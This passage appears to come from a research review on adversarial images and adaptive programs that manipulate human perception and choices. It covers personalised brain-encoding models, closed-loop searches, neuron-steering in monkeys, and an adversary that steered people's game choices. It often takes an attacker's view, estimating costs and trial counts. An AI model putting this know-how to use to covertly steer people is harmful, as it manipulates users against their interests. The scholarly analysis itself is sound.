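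In all six brain regions, the pictures made for one person resembled each other more than they resembled the pictures made for other people. For a region that responds mainly to faces, two people's pictures featured young children, a third person's showed adult faces with bright graphics and lettering, and a fourth's mostly showed groups of adults.

Chen and colleagues checked these differences against ordinary photographs. They ranked the photographs each person had seen by predicted response and tested whether two people with similar top photographs also had similar generated pictures. Across the 28 pairs of people, the correlation between the two similarities was 0.80 for the face region and 0.62 for a region that responds to bodies. It was not significant in the other four regions.

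Most of this compares one set of predictions with another. The models that ranked the photographs had learned from the same scans as the models that guided the search, so they may share errors. The eight people had also mostly seen different photographs, which could make their models differ even if their brains did not. When the researchers ranked the photographs by measured responses instead, the match was significant only for the face region.

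No one went back into the scanner to look at the pictures made for them, either. The paper's scanner test used six new people and aimed at the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, with pictures based on the average of all eight models. Pictures designed to raise the amygdala's response raised it more than neutral photographs did, but no more than the best ordinary photographs. Pictures designed to lower the response had no significant effect compared with the neutral ones. The test supports the idea that strangers share some sensitivities.

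### What the scanner has measured

An earlier study by several of the same researchers, *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* (Gu, Jamison and colleagues, 2023), did test pictures tailored to individuals. The researchers scanned six people while they viewed 480 pictures, then built a model of each person by fitting a weighted average of eight existing models to that person's responses. In a second session, each person saw pictures chosen or generated for the face region of their own brain, along with pictures meant for the group and for the other five people.

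In the region that the pictures targeted, pictures personalized to the viewer had no significant advantage over those for other people or for the group. In three face regions at later stages of processing, generated pictures made for the viewer beat those made for other people by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations of the response. They clearly beat the group's pictures in only one region. Choosing ordinary photographs to suit the viewer did not help.

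These personal models had only about 2 percent as much data as the original eight, so better ones might do more. Gu and colleagues also found that two people's responses to the same pictures correlated at between 0 and 0.35. Both scanner noise and differences between people lower these correlations. In most cases, repeated measurements of one person agreed better than measurements of two people did.

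Even a real difference between two people's brain responses may not predict a difference in what they see. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (Chong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied the same eight people as *NeuroVolve*. Each person had arranged 100 pictures, placing those they judged similar close together. Two people whose brains responded in similar ways were no more likely to arrange the pictures in similar ways (the correlation across the 28 pairs was −0.19, not significant), although eight people are too few to rule out a weak link. A picture that excites one person's face region more than another's may therefore look the same to both.

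A general model of how people judge similarity had an average correlation of 0.245 with each person's arrangement. After Chong and colleagues used the arrangements to reweight the model's features for each person, the average correlation on pictures held back from the fitting rose to 0.314, and it improved for all eight people. As with the digits, the general model provided most of the predictive accuracy, and a small amount of personal data improved it.

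### One image for many people, or for one

An attacker showing one image to many people should rely on what their perception has in common, as Gaziv's targeted images did. Differences between viewers may explain some of those images' failures, but fitting an image to one viewer would usually make it less effective on the others. In the weighted-sum model, doing so would cut the effect on everyone else from a fraction √ρ to a fraction ρ.

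Wei and colleagues sorted their 246 participants into eight clusters, and a model tuned to one person predicted the responses of others in the same cluster better than those of people outside it. An attacker who could tell which type a viewer belonged to may therefore be able to make a few images, each for one type, instead of one for each person.

The evidence favours targeting one person by starting with a shared model and adding a few hundred of that person's answers. This makes the person somewhat easier to target on pictures that people already disagree about, but there is no reason yet to think they will misread a clear photograph that everyone else reads correctly. The personal part of Canas-Bajo and Whitney's face templates was similarly small, but the templates came from few trials with heavy noise, which can hide large differences between people. Nobody has measured ρ for small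 changes to clear photographs, so Kriegeskorte's private weak points remain possible.

If adversarial examples specific to one person exist, differences between people also make them harder to find. When people have less in common, an attacker could gain more from a model of one person, but a model shared across people helps less in building it, so more of it has to come from that person's own answers.

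Confirming a modest advantage for a personal image would take many trials with the target. If a personal image shifted someone's answers 6 percentage points further than a group image did, with both rates near one half, the difference would reach two standard errors after about 560 answers to each kind of image. At two seconds a trial, all of those answers would take about 37 minutes.

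## Does adapting to a person's answers make the search cheaper, and do people adapt back?

An attacker who has fitted a model to one person's answers can use it to compute a single image, or can show the person each image, update the model with their answer and try again. The second approach, a closed loop, combines transfer with questioning. The model supplies directions for changing the image that would take far too long to measure on a person, and the person's answers correct the model where it is wrong.

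Unlike a classifier with fixed parameters, a person may change while the search adapts to their answers, so their early answers may no longer match how they would respond later.

### Letting a model choose the questions

A robust network can propose a few dozen fixed patterns, or directions, and searching over their weights takes far fewer answers than searching over 150,528 pixel values. Under the assumptions behind the earlier estimate for reverse correlation, 500 answers about 50 directions give 87 percent of the best effect those directions allow. At two seconds per answer, that takes 17 minutes, compared with 84 hours to estimate a half-strength gradient over every pixel value.

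Searching only along these directions limits how well the attack can work, however, because no number of answers will lead the attacker to a weakness that lies outside them. Nobody appears to have measured this limit for directions that come from a robust network.

The search needs fewer questions mostly because there are fewer unknowns, and this would be true even if the attacker fixed the list of questions in advance. Adapting helps the attacker avoid questions with predictable answers. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit when both answers are equally likely, but only 0.08 bits when one has a 99 percent chance. A good adaptive search therefore keeps moving towards pictures the person is undecided about.

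### A loop that finds when a change becomes visible

Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2025), in *MAME*, built a loop of this kind to study *metamers*, pictures that differ physically but look the same to a person. They took their directions from a robust ResNet-50 with the same training budget as Gaziv's most effective network. They showed it 1,000 photographs and, at an early, a middle and a late layer, recorded which features tended to occur together. They then used a statistical method to find the main ways in which the photographs differed, kept three per layer, and explored each one forwards and backwards, for 18 directions in total.

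On each trial, a program used 50 gradient steps to shift a photograph by a chosen amount along one direction. The method needs each new image within two to three seconds so the participant doesn't have to wait long. Participants saw the original and altered photographs in random order, for 200 milliseconds each. They then saw one of the two again and said which it was.

After two correct answers in a row, the next change along that direction was one step smaller, and after a mistake it was one step larger. This rule settles at the size of change where the person has a 50 percent chance of giving two correct answers in a row. If p is the chance of a correct answer, then p² = 0.5, so the person is right 70.7 percent of the time.

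Eight people each completed 1,350 trials over two days, with 25 trials for each direction at each of three positions away from the centre of gaze. Each person's sessions took 2.25 to 3 hours in total, which comes to $27 to $36 at $12 an hour.

People needed larger changes to notice a shift in early-layer features than in later-layer ones, according to all four measures of the difference between the pictures. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network's early processing resembles human vision less than its later processing does, so an attacker should probably choose directions in the later layers' features.

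The participants' answers controlled only how far a picture moved along a direction that the network had already fixed, and no trial combined two directions. The researchers drew the photographs from a set of 614 to stop people memorising them, so each threshold is an average over many photographs for one direction and does not identify the weak point of any single photograph.

Noticing that two pictures differ is also a much weaker effect than seeing a picture as a different category. Kamao and colleagues point out that their loop could use category judgments instead, but they did not try this.

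### Fitting a model to neurons overnight

Electrodes give an attacker much more detailed answers than button presses do. In a 2025 study of three macaques, Gaziv and colleagues recorded from about ten sites at a time in the inferior temporal cortex, the area Guo's team had studied. On the first day, they showed a monkey 10,000 to 11,000 photographs, twice each, and every showing produced a graded response from each site. Each showing took 200 milliseconds, including the blank that followed, so the whole set took little more than an hour of screen time.

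Overnight, the researchers fitted a robust ResNet-50 to these responses and used it to alter new photographs, with about 5,000 gradient steps per image. They aimed to push the sites' joint response in a chosen direction, for example by raising one site's activity without changing the others. On the second day, they showed the monkey the original and altered versions.

Shifts are given in standard deviations of a site's usual responses to photographs, so about four units cover its normal range. Across four experiments with mixed directions, the average shift in the intended direction was 2.7 units, roughly two and a half times the unintended shift in other directions. The model ranked the directions fairly well by how easy they were to achieve but overestimated the shifts, predicting 4 to 10 units in simulations, depending on the direction.

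More data might not fix the overestimate. Gaziv and colleagues replaced the monkey with units from their own network, so that the model was of exactly the right kind. Even when they fitted it to as many images as ImageNet contains, the ratio of intended to unintended effect was five times worse than predicted. An attacker needs to predict the effect of a tailored change, which is evidently harder than predicting responses to ordinary photographs.

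The model also predicted that adding the same perturbation to every photograph would have an average effect of zero on these neurons. If the model is right, an attacker has to compute a new perturbation for each picture.

The altered photographs looked nearly unchanged to the researchers, but nobody tested what the monkeys saw. Gaziv and colleagues suggest that many different states of this brain area may correspond to the same percept. If so, an attacker could change the neurons' activity a great deal without changing what the animal recognises.

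This loop also ran only once, with one day of measurement and one of testing. Guo's team repeated a similar cycle for six days, and their perturbations became more effective over that time, which is the best evidence that repeated correction helps.

### Steering people's choices

The clearest case of a program that adapts to people and changes what they do involves decisions rather than perception. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained a small neural network on the choices people made in a simple game. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to manipulate that network, and had it play against new people. Training the adversary on live people would have taken too long, because it needed hundreds of thousands of practice rounds.

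| Game | What the adversary controlled | People used to train the model | New people tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of two squares, some of which earn a reward | Which squares would pay on each trial | 484 | 157 | People chose the adversary's preferred square 70% of the time, against 50% for no preference |
| Press a key for common signals, hold back for rare ones | The order of the signals | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors per person, against 9.5 with a random order |
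| Invest money with a partner over ten rounds | How much the partner paid back | 232 | 209 | The adversary earned more than a partner that repaid at random |

In the first game, the adversary had to make exactly 25 rewards available on each square, so it could not reward people only for choosing its target square. It placed the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that square, so most of those rewards went unseen. It rewarded the target square often at first and less often later, which saved rewards for the rest of the game. When someone switched to the other square, it briefly rewarded the target more often to bring them back.

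*Attractor Inversion* re-examines this game with fitted networks of only four units and finds that the adversary significantly changes only the preferences that people drift towards after unrewarded choices. This fits the strategy of hiding rewards.

In the investment game, the adversary repaid generously at first and then cut its repayments sharply. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another version to equalize the players' final earnings, and it narrowed the gap, so the same method can serve a benign goal.

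In the first and third games, the adversary ran in a closed loop. After every choice, the model updated its summary of the person's history, and the adversary used this summary to decide its next move. The parameters of both stayed fixed, so one adversary adapted to each new player without retraining. In the game with rare signals, the adversary ran in an open loop, ignoring the person's responses, and still caused extra errors. The researchers report no game played in both open and closed loop, so their results do not show how much the adaptation contributed.

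The adversary did much better when it was designed for a model of human choices. In simulated play against that model, it reached 76.4 percent, while an adversary designed for a standard learning algorithm reached only 58.1 percent. Against real people, the adversary designed for the model reached the 70 percent in the table. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that differences between the groups of people may explain the shortfall. They also warn of *extrapolation error*, which arises because an adversary pushes people into situations that ordinary play rarely produces, where the model has had little data to learn from. Anyone who fits a model to people's answers about ordinary photographs and then uses it to design unusual ones faces the same problem.

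### Sixty answers per person

A human-in-the-loop search can also work with very few answers if it adjusts very few numbers. Schoinas, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Deep Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Retinal Implants Using Sighted Participants*, tested a way of tuning implants that give blind people some vision by producing blobs of light, whose size and shape vary between users. Seventeen sighted students viewed simulations of these blobs on a screen, and each student's simulation had its own hidden settings for 13 parameters.

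On each trial, a program showed the student two versions of a digit, one made with its current best guess at the settings and one with the alternative whose quality was most uncertain. The student picked the version that looked more like the digit. Sixty choices provide at most 60 bits of information, or fewer than five bits per parameter. Rajagopalan and colleagues offered more than two pictures at a time to get more information from each choice, since picking one of four can provide two bits.

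In the main test, 16 of the 17 students preferred the tuned version to both untuned alternatives. But their choices during tuning matched a simulated user's only about half the time, about what chance would produce. The program chose pairs whose ranking was still uncertain, so many pairs were probably close. The final pixel-by-pixel error was 0.27, compared with 0.07 in earlier tests with simulated users. The students were probably judging more than pixel accuracy, and their answers still led to pictures they liked better.

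The preference was weakest when the hidden settings lay outside the range the researchers had used to train their image-generating network. In that case, three students preferred an untuned version. Feedback can evidently correct a model's settings more easily than make up for things the model never learned.

The students were deliberately helping the program make a clearer digit. An attacker who wants an unwitting person to misread a picture gets no such help, and may learn little from the person's ordinary answers about which change to try next.

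### How a person changes during the search

In the weighted-sum model, a change in the person during the search is like switching to a different person. If their template at the end correlates at 0.7 with the one they used at the start, an image fitted to the early answers has at most 70 percent of the best possible effect by the end. The attacker can discard old answers, but the remaining ones give a noisier estimate of the current template.

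Learning is the best-documented source of such change. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) taught people to tell apart unfamiliar moths, skin lesions and samples of colon tissue. Participants learned the correct answer after each training trial. For one group, the researchers also started with easier pictures and used a robust network to strengthen the features of the correct category, making smaller changes as training went on. In the moth task, these changes never exceeded an ℓ2 budget of 8.

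Everyone then took a test on unaltered pictures with no feedback. The group trained on altered pictures scored above chance by a margin 33 to 72 percent larger than the control group's. For example, if the control group had scored 20 points above chance, the other group would have scored 27 to 34 points above it. Its training also took 20 to 23 percent less time. So pictures altered by a model can change how people later classify other pictures, at least in categories they are just learning.

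If an attacker's pictures came with correct answers, people might learn to ignore the misleading features, but false answers might teach them to rely on those features. Talbot and colleagues tested only accurate feedback meant to help, and no experiment seems to have tested either possibility. Feedback would probably change people's judgments less for familiar categories such as "dog" than for unfamiliar moth species.

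Habituation, a weaker response to something seen repeatedly, is harder to avoid. To keep it out of their monkey recordings, Gaziv and colleagues showed the original and altered photographs in random order. But a search that refines one image has to show near-copies of it repeatedly. The attacker could spread the trials over many photographs, as Kamao's team did, but would learn only which directions of change work on average. If the best change depends on the photograph, as the monkey model predicts, that average may be of little use. Nobody appears to have measured how an adversarial image's effect on people changes over hundreds of similar trials.

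Even without learning, a person's perception varies from one moment to the next. The Necker cube is a line drawing of a box whose front face can appear to be either of two squares. According to *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, previous experience, alertness, mood and chance all affect which one a person sees, and the view can flip spontaneously. A slight change to the drawing can also favour one view. An attacker working near the boundary between two interpretations therefore has to tell whether the latest change caused a flip or whether it would have happened anyway.

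Gaziv and colleagues and Veerabadran's team found that looking at a picture for longer gave people little protection against adversarial changes. But their viewing-time tests did not vary how many altered versions of the picture people had already seen. Someone who has judged 300 versions of one cat picture has had many chances to notice what keeps changing.

A person may also begin to suspect manipulation. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) reports that people playing games about trust and fairness became less trusting and cooperative when they knew that an AI was making their partner's decisions. When they were unsure, they behaved normally. A model fitted to unsuspecting players might therefore fail once they find out that an AI is involved. These games test social choices, and it is unclear whether suspicion would change what someone sees in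 a photograph.

People do not necessarily win by adapting, either. In *Evaluating Models of Human Behavior*, people played against a computer defence that was fixed, random or adaptive, and had the most trouble learning to beat the adaptive one. Dezfouli's adversary steered players by choosing which rewards they received. This relied on their learning, since a player who ignored past rewards would have been harder to steer. Learning defeats an attacker who assumes a fixed target, but an attacker with a good model of how the person learns can exploit it.

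### Would an image made live for one person work better?

Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers behind the Veerabadran experiments, thinks the small effects found so far point to a serious danger. In his talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* (2023), he imagined a system that uses a person's online history to generate video, audio and text live for that one brain. He said "I wouldn't stand a chance" against such a system, and expected it could make him addicted or outraged, or get him to buy any given brand of soda.

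His evidence was the bias of two to three percentage points at a perturbation of 2 levels out of 255. He also showed the audience a pair of altered pictures and asked which looked more like a cat. He estimated that about 50 percent more hands went up for the picture that the networks favoured, a split of 60 to 40. This effect is much larger than the one in the experiments, but it came from a single pair of pictures, and people could see each other vote.

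The argument is that artificial networks can be strongly controlled and some of that control carries over to people, so a better-fitted attack might carry over much more. Veerabadran and colleagues are more cautious. They stress that the perturbations affect machines far more than people, but still find any effect on people concerning.

The main reply draws the opposite conclusion from the same transfer result. If one image sways systems as different as a neural network and a human brain, its effect probably comes from features that any good observer of photographs would use. A cat-like edge makes a picture look slightly more like a cat to everyone. This is very different from an arbitrary pattern that exploits the wiring of one person's brain to make them do something unrelated to the picture. On this view, better attacks on people will produce pictures that look more and more like the target,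 as Gaziv's do.

Some evidence supports this reply. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that perturbations from ordinary targeted and untargeted attacks contain features people can identify, even though the attacks were not designed to produce them. Elsayed and colleagues likewise described their images as illusions that networks and people share.

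But researchers computed these images on networks and then tested them on people, so any image that worked had to rely on something networks and people have in common. Such a search would almost never find a pattern that worked on only one person. Transfer therefore explains the known human adversarial examples, but it doesn't show that examples specific to one person don't exist. A small shared effect is equally weak evidence that large effects specific to one person do exist.

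The monkey recordings come closest to a test of private sensitivities, since the researchers fitted the model to particular sites in one animal. They pushed those sites beyond their normal range with changes that were hard to see, which is more than the shared-feature view predicts. But they did not test what the monkeys saw, so the result shows only that neurons have such sensitivities. For people, models tuned to individuals have so far improved predictions by a few percentage points, mostly on pictures that were already ambiguous.

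The main obstacle for an attacker would be the lack of a sufficiently accurate model of the person, rather than computing power. The person can change during the trials needed to build such a model. Gaziv's team reported taking up to three seconds to alter each photograph. At that speed, altering every frame of a video at 30 frames per second would need up to 90 data-centre processors, which would cost about 180 dollars an hour at two dollars each. An attacker who generates the video also knows every frame in advance, so the delay need not matter.

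Sohl-Dickstein's scenario may not need hidden patterns. A feed that learns which videos keep someone watching uses ordinary, visible content and gets feedback from every swipe. Such a feed resembles Dezfouli's reward game more than an altered photograph of a panda, because the person sees each video correctly and the system influences what they do next.
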